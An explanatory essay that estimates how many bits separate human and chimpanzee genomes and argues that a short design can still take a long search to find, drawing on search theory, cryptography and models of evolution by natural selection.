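# Few bits of design versus the difficulty of finding them by search

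## How large is the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, and what is inferred from it?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and their DNA is still very similar, yet only humans have grammar, writing and science. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from the small genetic difference that ape and human minds must differ little in design. On this view, researchers who could build an AI with roughly an ape's abilities would be a short step away from human-level AI, a system that can do what a capable person can do across the full range of mental work. The main objection is that a design can have a short description and still take a very long time to find. Both the argument and the objection depend on how much information the genetic difference holds.

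### Letters, bits and bytes

DNA is a chain of chemical units called base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds, written A, C, G or T, so a genome (an organism's complete DNA) can be written as a long string of these letters. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of four letters takes two such choices, so a base pair can carry at most two bits, and four base pairs fit into a byte, which is eight bits.

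The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's announcement *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005). At two bits each, that makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, roughly the contents of a compact disc. (A person carries two copies, but they differ so little that the second adds almost no information.) The true information content is lower because much of the sequence is repeated. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeats make up more than half of the DNA outside the sex chromosomes of apes, and a passage takes few extra bits to specify the second time it appears.

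Most of the 750 megabytes also seems to have no effect on whether a person survives and reproduces. The evidence is indirect but good, and comes from mutations, which are mostly copying errors and occur all over the genome. Where the exact letters matter, a mutation usually does harm, its carriers leave fewer descendants, and it disappears. Elsewhere mutations accumulate. Biologists can therefore compare the genomes of several mammals and look for stretches with unusually few changes. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) did this with insertions and deletions, which add or remove letters. It calculated how far apart these would lie if chance alone placed them, found more long undisturbed stretches than that predicts, and estimated from the excess that selection now maintains 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2. A later comparison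 of 240 mammal species, reviewed in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023), gives at least 11.6 percent. A tenth is a fair middle figure, and comes to some 300 million base pairs, or 75 megabytes.

A much higher figure, 80 percent, comes from ENCODE, a project that cataloged biochemical activity along the genome, such as the places where proteins attach or where the cell copies DNA into RNA. Rands and colleagues object that defining function by biochemical activity makes the result depend on the choice of experiments and statistical cutoffs. Activity is also a poor sign of usefulness. Ponting notes that in the 240-species comparison, 88 percent of 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins bind showed no sign that selection had preserved them.

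### Thirty-five million letters

*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reported the first full comparison of the two species, using a draft genome from a single captive male named Clint. It found about 35 million single-letter differences, or 1.23 percent of the sequence that could be compared, and about five million insertions and deletions. Many of the insertions and deletions are long, and they cover about 90 million letters, some 3 percent of each genome. For this reason, *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* (Varki and Altheide, 2005) put the overall difference at about 4 percent, rather than the 1 percent given in popular accounts.

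The consortium estimated that 14 to 22 percent of the single-letter differences are at positions that still vary among living chimpanzees or among living humans, so these differences do not separate the species. The rest are fixed, meaning that a variant has spread to every member of a population. According to NHGRI, there are about ten times as many differences between a human and a chimpanzee as between any two humans, and about a sixtieth as many as between a human and a mouse.

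The 2005 draft had gaps, mostly in repetitive regions that the methods of the time could not assemble. Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all of them in 2025, with complete genomes of the chimpanzee and five other apes. The new figures for the difference are much larger than the old ones, but do not necessarily refute them. In a simple alignment, between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of one ape genome failed to match another. For humans and chimpanzees, Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* gives a difference of about 15 percent in a direct, complete comparison. But the same method yields differences of up to 9 percent among chimpanzees, so a good part of the 15 percent must come from DNA that changes fast without affecting what makes an animal a chimpanzee. Yoo and colleagues also ascribe part of the mismatch to the technical difficulty of aligning repeats.

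The single-letter count has held up better. *MUMmer4*, a paper on alignment software, reports a divergence of 1.93 percent between more complete versions of the two genomes. It suggests that the rise from 1.23 percent is likely due to the extra sequence and to a different method, which may have counted more small insertions and deletions. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the complete ape genomes, still refers to tens of millions of mutations between the species. The figure of 35 million is therefore still the right order of magnitude. The older work underestimated the amount of large-scale rearrangement and duplication.

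### From letters to megabytes

A count of letters is not yet a count of bits. The usual conversion goes as follows.

1. Start with the 35 million single-letter differences and keep the half that arose on the human line, the line of descent that leads from the common ancestor to living people. Varki and Altheide assume an even split; to find out on which side a particular change fell, one looks at a third species such as the orangutan. That leaves 17.5 million changes.
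2. Keep a tenth of these as possibly functional, since selection maintains about a tenth of the genome. That leaves 1.75 million.
3. Work out the bits for each change, which has a position and a new letter. To name a position among 3 billion from scratch takes about 31 bits, but a list in order needs only the distance from one change to the next. With 17.5 million changes in 3 billion letters the average distance is about 170, and an efficient code for such distances uses about 9 bits. The new letter is one of three alternatives, which adds 1.6 bits. The sum is a little over 10.
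4. Multiply 1.75 million changes by 10 bits. The result is 17.5 million bits, or about 2.2 megabytes.

The third step tacitly assumes that the functional changes lie within the functional tenth of the genome, and that the reader of the list already knows the boundaries of that tenth. If the changes could lie anywhere, the distances would grow tenfold and each change would take about 14 bits, for a total of 3 megabytes. The second step is also rough, but it has some independent support. NHGRI states that as many as 3 million of the differences may lie in protein-coding genes or other functional areas. Half of that, 1.5 million changes, would take just under 2 megabytes.

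Other decisions about what to include move the answer by a factor of more than a thousand.

| What goes into the count | Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed to turn the chimpanzee draft into the human one | 35 million letters, 5 million insertions and deletions | 60 megabytes |
| All single-letter changes on the human line | 17.5 million letters | 23 megabytes |
| A tenth of those changes | 1.75 million letters | 2 megabytes |
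| The fastest-changing regions of Luo and colleagues, spelled out in full | 1.7 million letters | 0.4 megabytes |
| One altered building block in each human protein | about 22,000 changes | 0.04 megabytes |

The top row consists of about 41 megabytes for the single letters, 11 for the sequence that only humans have, and 7 for the places where insertions and deletions occur. The complete genomes of 2025 would raise it. Yoo and colleagues found an average of 327 million letters of structurally divergent sequence per ape lineage, which would fill 80 megabytes if one wrote it out in full. Nobody would need to, because so much of it is repetition. Even the parts that may matter for the brain can be cheap in this sense. Several human-specific genes that Yoo and colleagues connect with the evolution of the frontal cortex, *NOTCH2NL* among them, arose when a stretch of DNA was duplicated. A duplicate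 may run to tens of thousands of letters, yet the instruction "copy this stretch to that place" fits into about a hundred bits. (Later mutations in the copy cost extra.)

The bottom row rests on the consortium's finding that the typical protein differs between the species by only two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with one change in each lineage. This figure surely understates the differences that matter, since most functional DNA does not code for proteins but helps to control when and where genes switch on. The fourth row rests on the 1,596 regions that Luo and colleagues identified as changing fastest on the way to modern humans, some of which act as switches for genes in the developing brain. But high local mutation rates explain part of that speed, and a change outside these regions could matter just as much.

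Most of the changes in any row are probably neutral, meaning they make no difference to survival or reproduction. The consortium attributes most of the differences to genetic drift, the rise and fall of variants by chance alone. *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions* likewise reports that the overwhelming majority of variants on the human line are predicted to be neutral. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* counts fixed changes in DNA that is accessible to the cell's machinery in the developing skeleton of the hand and foot, and finds 2.46 million on the human line and 2.01 million on the chimpanzee line. Chimpanzees have accumulated nearly as many of these changes as humans without acquiring anything like human intelligence, so such counts reflect elapsed time far more than improvement.

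The changes that matter must account for all the differences between the two species, not just intelligence. Varki and Altheide list well over a hundred traits with known or proposed differences, including sweat glands, resistance to malaria, the age at which the pelvis fuses and the salt content of tears. Only an unknown fraction of the changes concerns intelligence, and population genetics separately limits how many bits selection could have put into the genome in the time available. The rule of keeping a tenth may, however, discard something important, because Luo and colleagues report that some of the regions they study became functional only recently, out of DNA that had been neutral. Two megabytes is best read as a generous estimate, good to perhaps a factor of a few, of all the functional changes rather than of those responsible for human intelligence.

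### The inference

With these figures the argument about AI can be set out in steps.

1. The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small: a few megabytes if one counts what may be functional, and tens of megabytes if one counts everything.
2. The genome carries the inherited design of the brain, so the change in design from ape-like to human-like intelligence was small.
3. A machine with ape-like intelligence would therefore be a small change in design away from human-level AI.
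4. Researchers can make small changes in design quickly, so human-level AI may follow soon after.

The first step of the inference is secure, because even 60 megabytes is small compared with ordinary commercial software, and one estimate for the entire brain is only 7.5 megabytes.

The second inference has more support than one might expect, because biology offers clear cases in which a tiny genetic change falls in an important place. Scientific American's *What Makes Us Human?* describes one, a stretch of 118 DNA letters called HAR1. Chickens and chimpanzees, whose lineages split some 300 million years ago, differ at only 2 of these letters, while chimpanzees and humans differ at 18. HAR1 is active in nerve cells that guide the layout of the developing cerebral cortex. What the 18 changes do there is still unknown, but they can be written down in about a dozen bytes. Human brain volume has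 more than tripled since the common ancestor, and that kind of growth may well need few instructions if they amount to making more of what is already there.

One qualification is that genes specify a brain that learns, and much of what an adult human can do comes from language, upbringing and culture. Varki and Altheide similarly attribute the differences between the species to many genetic changes interacting with physiological, environmental and cultural factors. A few megabytes of the genome could hold a better learning algorithm, the procedure by which a brain changes itself in response to experience, but not the things the brain has learned. This is consistent with the argument, since AI researchers also build systems that learn. A second qualification, more awkward for the argument, is that two megabytes is the size of an edit to an ape. The edit relies on the rest of the genome, the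 cell that reads it and the body that grows from it. Whether the same edit would be small for a machine depends on how closely the machine's design resembles an ape's brain, which the genetic comparison does not measure.

### Writing it down and finding it

The central objection grants the first three steps and attacks the fourth. The premises concern description length, while the conclusion concerns search cost.

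The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest complete specification in a given language. Its conditional description length is the number of bits needed when something else is already given. For example, a software patch specifies a new version of a program to a computer that has the old one. The 2 megabytes are an estimate of the conditional description length of part of the human genome, given the genome of the common ancestor. Search effort is the number of candidates tried before finding a good one, multiplied by the effort of testing each.

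Something that takes few bits to describe can still take a long time to find by search. Suppose a safe opens to three numbers in the right order, each between 0 and 99. There are a million combinations, so the right one has a description length of about 20 bits, less than three bytes. An owner who has written it down can open the door in seconds. A thief who doesn't have it, trying one combination every ten seconds without a break, needs 58 days on average and 116 at worst.

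Now suppose the thief knows last year's combination and knows that the owner has since changed only the last number. The conditional description length is less than 7 bits, and the thief needs at most 100 tries, or 17 minutes. The original inference is partly right, because a small edit to a known starting point leaves fewer possibilities to search than a design from nothing. But suppose the thief knows nothing of the old combination, and the lock is so badly made that the dial clicks whenever a number is right. The thief can then find each number separately, in at most 300 tries, or 50 minutes. The combination still takes 20 bits to write down, but the search is shorter because there is more feedback, meaning that each test reveals more about the candidate.

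The 2 megabytes of genetic difference correspond to the scrap of paper. They include variants that spread through the whole population but omit the far greater number that arose in some individual and died out, so comparing living species cannot reveal how much searching produced the difference. The objection is only that the size of the difference cannot settle how long evolution's search was, let alone how long researchers' search would be. To estimate the latter, one would also have to know what the researchers start with, how many candidates they must test, and what they learn from the ones that fail.

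## Why can a short design take a very long search to find?

The length of a design fixes only the size of the search space, the set of all candidates a search could try. Search time also depends on how many of those candidates would work, what the searcher learns from the ones that fail, and how long each test takes. Two designs of the same length can therefore differ in search time by a factor of billions.

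### One target of forty bits

A string of 40 zeros and ones fits into five bytes. If only one such string is correct, a search has to find it among 2^40 candidates, about 1.1 trillion.

If a test returns only pass or fail, each failure rules out a single string and gives no information about the others. No method is then faster on average than trying the strings one by one, which takes about 5.5 × 10^11 tries, or half the list.

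If each test returns the number of correct bits, a searcher can find a 40-bit string in at most 41 tests. The searcher tests any string, then flips one bit at a time and tests again after each flip, keeping the change if the count rises and undoing it if the count falls. This takes one initial test and at most one more for each bit.

A design made of parts lies in between. Suppose the string consists of ten blocks of four bits, and the searcher can test each block separately, pass or fail. Each block has 16 possible settings, so the whole string takes at most 160 tests. The length of the search depends on the largest part that the searcher has to get right all at once. With two blocks of twenty bits, the maximum would be 2.1 million tests.

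A searcher needs 40 bits of information to single out one string among 2^40. Each flip yields one bit because its two outcomes are equally likely. At the start, a pass-or-fail test of the whole string yields only about 4 × 10^-11 bits on average, because a pass is so unlikely.

So far, we have assumed that only one string is acceptable. If a fraction 2^-m of the strings is acceptable, each random draw succeeds with probability 2^-m, so random sampling takes about 2^m draws on average. For m = 10, that is about 1,024 draws, whether the strings are 40 bits or 40 million bits long.

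The cost of a test then turns these counts into time.

| Feedback on the 40-bit string | Tests needed | At a billion tests a second | At one test a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, one correct string | 5.5 × 10^11 on average | 9 minutes | 1.5 billion years |
| Pass or fail, one string in 1,024 acceptable | about 1,000 on average | a microsecond | 3 years |
| Pass or fail for each of ten blocks | at most 160 | less than a microsecond | 5 months |
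| Number of correct bits | at most 41 | less than a microsecond | 6 weeks |

Testing many candidates side by side shortens the wait, but the total work stays the same.

Real searches seldom fit one row of the table. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a search through a space of nearly this size, but with rougher feedback. The search was for a cellular automaton rule, which derives each row of colored cells from the row before. With three colors, a rule has 26 entries that can vary, each with three possible values, which gives 2.5 trillion possible rules, or 41 bits. The goal was a pattern that survives for as many rows as possible and then dies out. The search started from a rule under which everything dies at once, changed one entry at a time at random, and kept every change that did not shorten the lifetime. Different runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and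 723 rows.

The search progressed in jumps between long plateaus. On a plateau, it accumulated neutral changes, which affected the lifetime only once combined with a later change. Many designs were also acceptable. One successful rule used only 18 of its 26 entries, so 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern.

In a smaller space of 524,288 symmetrical two-color rules, the Wolfram Institute was able to compare the stepwise search with an exhaustive one. A series of single changes to the starting rule could produce all but two of the 77 distinct patterns. Every path to those two passed through rules that selection would reject. A lifetime in rows is an arbitrary goal, and the example cannot show how often selection blocks every path to a biological design in the same way.

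### Searching through programs

The design of a learning algorithm is a program, and in 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general method of searching for programs, called universal search. It requires only a way to check solutions. It runs all possible programs at once and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every additional bit of length. A program of n bits gets a share of 2^-n, so if it could solve the problem alone in time T, it will finish after about 2^n × T. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that this holds for whichever program is best suited to the problem, without anyone needing to know in advance which one it is.

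A short description therefore puts an upper limit on search time, but a very high one. A 40-bit program that runs for one second turns up within 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years. For the 17.5 million bits of the functional changes on the human line, the corresponding factor is 2^17,500,000, which has more than five million digits. Evolution evidently did not search like that, and the actual search time can be anywhere below the limit. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether a better method could make search time grow polynomially with program length, as a fixed power such as the square, instead of exponentially, where each added bit multiplies the time by a constant factor.

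Experience with other problems lowers the limit. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, observed that a searcher who can reuse parts of old solutions needs fewer bits to specify a new one. Achille and Soatto prove that the base-2 logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits that the earlier data and the new solution share, so twenty shared bits can make a search about a million times faster. The theorem applies to problems with a reliable check, and reaching the greatest speed-up requires a learner that extracts everything useful from its data.

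Levin's formula includes running time as a separate factor, and even a short program can run for a very long time. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time that its shortest description, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because their shortest description is the list itself, which a computer only has to copy out. A deep object has a short description but takes a long computation to produce, such as a pattern that a simple rule generates only after billions of steps, with no shortcut.

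Depth slows a search by making each test take longer. By running two billion two-color rules, the Wolfram Institute found one whose pattern lasts exactly 308 rows and none whose pattern lasts 300. Likewise, a few altered letters in a genome are quick to write down, but testing their effect on intelligence requires growing the animal and letting it learn. If each test takes twenty years, even the 41 tests of the easiest search in the table take 820 years when done one after another.

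### Keys and proofs

Cipher designers deliberately create short targets that are hard to find. Cryptographic keys are commonly 128 bits, or 16 bytes, long. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find one. The designers also make sure the attacker gets no graded feedback, so a key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with sixty.

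This estimate assumes that the attacker has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Much of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. A proof that they exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, by showing that some problems with quickly checkable solutions are not quick to solve. At the end of November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs but still described a solution to P versus NP as yet to come, so the existence of one-way functions is unproved as well.

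In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a thirty-year-old assumption about how hard some searches are. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that independent researchers are examining the claim. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. It holds that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. If it is false, then for any fixed fraction of n, however small, some method keeps the exponent below it. The time could still grow faster than every power of n, so P versus NP would remain open. But experts would have underestimated how much structure a search can exploit in a problem they had studied for decades, which would be a reason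 for less confidence that other problems that seem to need exhaustive search really do.

A mathematical proof can be short and still hard to find, even though nobody hid it. That same October, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of certain functions in the theory of prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the original proof had eight pages, and that the mathematician Bryce Kerr shortened it to six and Ben Green of Oxford to five. Five pages fill perhaps 15 kilobytes, and an expert can check them in a few hours. The proof is this short only for a reader who already knows a lot of number theory, so 15 kilobytes is a conditional description length, much like the size of the genetic edit to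 an ape.

### Evolution as a search

In evolution, an organism's number of descendants sums up its whole life in one number. In *Evolvability* (2009), the Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant worked out what a search with such feedback can find. He considers a circuit in an organism that gives a yes-or-no response to n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of n proteins is present. Every combination of conditions has a best response. The circuit scores +1 when it gives that response and −1 otherwise, and its performance is its average score. In each generation, mutation supplies a limited number of variants. Selection keeps one that does noticeably better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to the best circuit from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only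 polynomially with n.

Two of Valiant's examples take the same number of bits to specify, but only one is evolvable. Suppose there are 40 proteins. One kind of circuit responds if all the proteins in a certain subset are present. Another kind, a parity function, responds if an odd number of the proteins in the subset are present. Either way, it takes 40 bits to specify the subset. Valiant proves that when all combinations of proteins are equally common, "all present" functions are evolvable and parity functions are not.

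With "all present" functions, small changes to a poor circuit can improve its score, sometimes indirectly. Suppose a circuit should respond only when three particular proteins are all present, but it currently always responds. It is wrong in seven eighths of cases. If a mutation makes it respond only when a fourth, irrelevant protein is present, it is wrong in only half, and later mutations can replace the irrelevant protein with the right ones. A parity function doesn't allow this gradual improvement, because a circuit with one wrong protein in its subset is right exactly half the time, the same as a circuit with twenty wrong proteins, so the feedback is again pass-or-fail.

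Yet parity functions are easy to learn from individual cases. Each combination of proteins, with its correct response, gives an equation about which proteins belong to the subset. Fifty random cases almost always suffice to determine all 40 bits, and a computer can solve the equations instantly. So the difficulty comes from adding up the results before using them.

Valiant's negative result requires no unproven assumption. His positive result is narrower, since it holds when all combinations are equally common, and he leaves open whether any significant class can evolve under every distribution of conditions. He also suggests that evolution as a whole proceeds in stages, with earlier results and a lucky environment making the next target reachable.

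A second model, of DNA sequences, comes from *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues ask how long a population takes to discover a new function, as opposed to improving an existing one. In the basic version, a sequence performs the function if it differs from an ideal sequence in at most a certain share of its positions. All other sequences are equally useless, and the population drifts among them at random.

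The outcome depends on whether that share reaches three quarters. Two random sequences in a four-letter alphabet differ at about three quarters of their positions, since three of the four possible letters at each position are wrong. Drift carries any sequence towards this distance from the ideal. If the target region extends that far, drift leads into it and the search time is polynomial in the length of the sequence. Otherwise drift leads away and the time is exponential, even for a population that starts a few steps outside the target. *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, the supplement by Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, gives the expected number of steps.

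| Share of positions that may be wrong | Sequence of 100 letters | Sequence of 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| One half | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| Three quarters | 183 | 2,666 |

Four billion years allow at most about 10^14 bacterial generations. Searching in parallel does not make the hard cases feasible. If the target is a sequence of 1,000 letters, of which half may be wrong, 10^24 independent populations would have less than one chance in 10^26 of finding it in that time. A target can be hard to find even when many sequences qualify. If up to 10 of 100 letters may be wrong, about 10^18 sequences qualify, but they make up only 2^-140 of the search space. Fitness that rises toward the ideal sequence helps only if the rise starts as far from it as random sequences are.

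Chatterjee and colleagues propose that a process they call regeneration can get around the barrier. Gene duplication, for example, may keep producing new starting sequences that are only a few mutations away from the target. For a gene of 1,000 letters and a distance of two mutations, each attempt has at least one chance in 16 million of going straight to the target. Most attempts fail, but a steady supply of new ones makes success nearly certain in polynomial time. In *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, a talk on the same work, Pavlogiannis (2014) adds that the time is also polynomial if, as with the ten blocks, the sequence consists of many short stretches that evolve independently and each stays fixed once it is right.

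The enormous numbers in the table come from assuming that everything outside the target is equally useless. That assumption may fit the origin of a wholly new gene, but it fits the human lineage much less well, because our ancestors had working primate brains that selection could modify. Regeneration is the closer analogy, but an important unknown is how many mutations had to occur together before any of them was beneficial.

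Sexual reproduction can also speed up the search by combining variants from different individuals. In the models that Chatterjee and colleagues review, the speedup is at most proportional to sequence length, which is too little to offset an exponential search time. A theorem of Gregory Valiant and Wan concerns combinations of n genes that bring a small advantage by satisfying some condition. With recombination, a large enough population will almost surely end up with only such combinations. The population size and number of generations required are polynomial in n and in the inverse of the share of combinations that satisfied the condition at the start. The guarantee is therefore useful if that share was one in a thousand, but worthless if it was one in 2^100.

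*To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) compares blind search, evolution and deliberate design in a single model. Each organism is a computer program that outputs a whole number, and larger numbers count as fitter. The target is the largest number that any program of N bits can output. Exhaustive search takes about 2^N mutations to reach it, random mutation with selection takes roughly N^2, and a designer who picks the mutations in the right order takes about N. For N = 40, ignoring constant factors, that is about a trillion mutations for exhaustive search, 1,600 for mutation with selection and 40 for the designer.

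The designer is fast because it gets feedback on one bit at a time. An organism's fitness corresponds to a lower bound on a certain number between 0 and 1. Mutation k raises this bound by 2^-k. If the new value is too high, the mutated program never stops and the original remains, so trying the mutations in order determines the number's binary digits one by one. Random mutation produces the same steps by chance. The wait for step k is roughly proportional to k, so the total wait for N steps grows roughly as N^2.

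Chaitin acknowledges that the model is artificial. It includes an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. A mutation can be any algorithm, including one that first computes the organism's fitness and then uses the result to build a better organism. Chaitin had been unable to show that progress accumulates with ordinary mutations, which alter a few bits. The model also has only one organism at a time rather than a population, and he has no proof that random evolution must be slower than design. The three growth rates show that a cumulative search can come much closer to design than to blind search, but we can't infer from them how efficient biological evolution was.

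### Long designs that are quick to find

Some very long designs are much easier to find than a 16-byte key. A neural network with 7 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than 6,000 times the 2.2 megabytes of the genetic edit. Yet training finds good values for the weights in about a million steps.

Training uses gradient descent. At each step, a computer runs the network on some examples and measures its error. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how a slight increase in each weight would change the error. Together, these calculations take about three times the work of running the network once. Getting the same information by altering one weight at a time would take 7 billion tests per step. The computer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and repeats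 the process with new examples. There are also many acceptable settings of the weights, so training does not have to find a particular one.

Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to have small and informative effects on the error. When they don't, as with parity functions of many variables, gradient descent fails in practice too. Moreover, the argument from the genome concerns the learning algorithm, not the weights, which hold what a network has learned. Changing one symbol in a program often breaks it, and there is usually no gradient to follow from a bad algorithm to a good one. Searches for algorithms therefore have poorer feedback, and experiments with automated program search give some idea of what they can still find.

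### Measuring a search in bits

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (Read the Sequences), treats both intelligence and natural selection as processes that hit small targets in large search spaces. A car is improbable in the sense that randomly shuffling its parts would hardly ever produce a vehicle of any kind. Bits of optimization measure this improbability. The number of bits is minus the base-two logarithm of the share of the search space that is at least as good as the design found. Finding the only correct 40-bit string takes 40 bits of optimization, while finding any string in the best 1/1,024 of the space takes 10. This measure is the m of the sampling rule.

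The number of bits of optimization measures what a search achieved, but not how many tests it took. Forty bits took 41 tests with one kind of feedback and 5.5 × 10^11 with another. The number of tests follows from the number of bits only for random sampling, which takes about 2^m tests for m bits. Comparing a search's number of tests with that figure shows how much better it did than random sampling.

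Bits of optimization also differ from description length. Most of the 35 million single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees are probably neutral. Each neutral difference makes the edit longer to describe but adds no bits of optimization, because other letters would have worked as well. For the same reason, the 17.5 million bits of possibly functional changes aren't an estimate of how much selection achieved. Measured rates of selection provide a separate limit on that. The number of bits of optimization also depends on the search space. Almost no random strings of 3 billion letters would make a living animal, let alone a clever one, but a great many small edits to an ape genome would. Anyone who states how many bits of optimization human intelligence took therefore has to specify the search space.

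In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates in a finite search space, with each assignment given equal weight. On this average, hill climbing does no better than picking at random, or even than deliberately moving away from good candidates, because the scores in a typical assignment are noise and the score of one string contains no information about its neighbors.

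So no method is best for every problem, and a search that beats random sampling does so because it suits the structure of its problem. The theorems don't show whether the problems people and animals face have such structure. Writing down a typical assignment of scores to 2^40 strings would take a table with a trillion unrelated entries, but scores that arise from physics or biology usually have a far shorter description, and similar candidates often get similar scores. Levin's universal search is consistent with the theorems because, when the scores are noise, the shortest program that quickly prints the best 40-bit string must in general contain the string itself, which makes the factor 2^n about 2^40 again.

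Search landscapes can fall anywhere between noise and perfect order. According to a comment on the forum post *Measuring the information-theoretic optimizing power of evolutionary-like processes*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman concluded that natural selection needs a moderately hilly landscape and fails on those that are too flat or too jagged. Where brain designs and learning algorithms fall in this range is an empirical question, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't help answer it.

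## How quickly can natural selection find useful changes?

A useful variant first has to arise by mutation in some individual. Natural selection then has to spread it until the whole population carries it (fixation). The time for each stage depends on the mutation rate, the population size and the advantage the variant gives its carriers.

### How a variant spreads

A new variant starts as a single copy. Suppose it gives an advantage s, so that carriers have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. With s = 0.03, each copy leaves an average of 1.03 copies in the next generation, but the number varies by chance, and more than a third of new copies leave none.

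Let p be the chance that a new copy founds a lineage that never dies out. The lineage dies out if every copy in the next generation fails in turn. If the number of copies varies as the number of independent random events does, the chance of that is e^(-(1+s)p), which must equal 1 − p. For small s the solution is about p = 2s. A variant with a 3 percent advantage therefore has only a 6 percent chance of fixation each time it arises. (The formula holds as long as s is small but well above one divided by the population size. Below that, the fate of a variant is mostly luck.)

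If the variant survives this early period, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. To reach fixation, the ratio must rise from about 1/N to about N, where N is the population size, which takes about 2 ln N / s generations. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a variant with a 3 percent advantage (s = 0.03), which takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. In a population of 100,000 it would take 768, so population size has little effect on the time, whereas halving the advantage doubles it.

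Geneticists often use an effective population size of about 10,000 for human ancestors. This is the size of an idealized population in which chance would change gene frequencies as much as in the real one. In a population of that size, a variant with a 1 percent advantage takes about 1,800 generations to spread to everyone, or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. Humans and chimpanzees split between six and seven million years ago, or about 260,000 generations. If useful variants could spread only one at a time, there would have been time for only about 140.

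A variant that helps only in combination with another can hardly spread until the other is common. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to individuals who also carry variant A. When 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Variants that help independently of each other can spread at the same time, and the total that selection can achieve then depends on how many it can promote at once.

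### One bit per generation

Selection requires some individuals to leave fewer descendants than others, but a population shrinks if too many leave none. If each pair has four offspring and the population stays constant, two of the four must die early or remain childless. Even if genes alone decided which two, selection would remove only half of the offspring in each generation. Halving the number of possibilities yields one bit of information, and in 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that a population can gain at most about one bit per generation.

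In 1995 Robert Worden extended this limit to populations that reproduce sexually. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates the result and defends it against later criticism. If a pair has n offspring on average, the limit is log2(n/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden measures information in an organism's traits instead of its DNA. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of body weights around the average shrinks from 10 kilograms to 5.

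At one bit per generation, selection could have added 260,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, to the human line since the split. Intelligence would account for only part of that.

The estimate of 260,000 bits is about a seventieth of the 2.2 megabytes of possibly functional changes, but the two figures are compatible because most of those changes are probably neutral. In a population of 10,000 people, each with two copies of the genome, a new variant starts as one copy among 20,000. Its share has to double about 14 times to reach everyone, which uses 14 bits. At that rate, 260,000 bits are enough to spread about 18,000 variants through the whole population, or 1 percent of the 1.75 million possibly functional changes.

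Worden similarly estimates that the design of an animal brain holds at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He assumes that animals have gone through 100 million generations since complex brains appeared, and that the nervous system's share of the information gained in each was a tenth of a bit, a figure he picks only for illustration. Because the human brain has grown rapidly only in the last two million years, he infers that it contains at most a few percent more design information than other primate brains, and that it differs from them mainly in having more circuits rather than new kinds of circuit.

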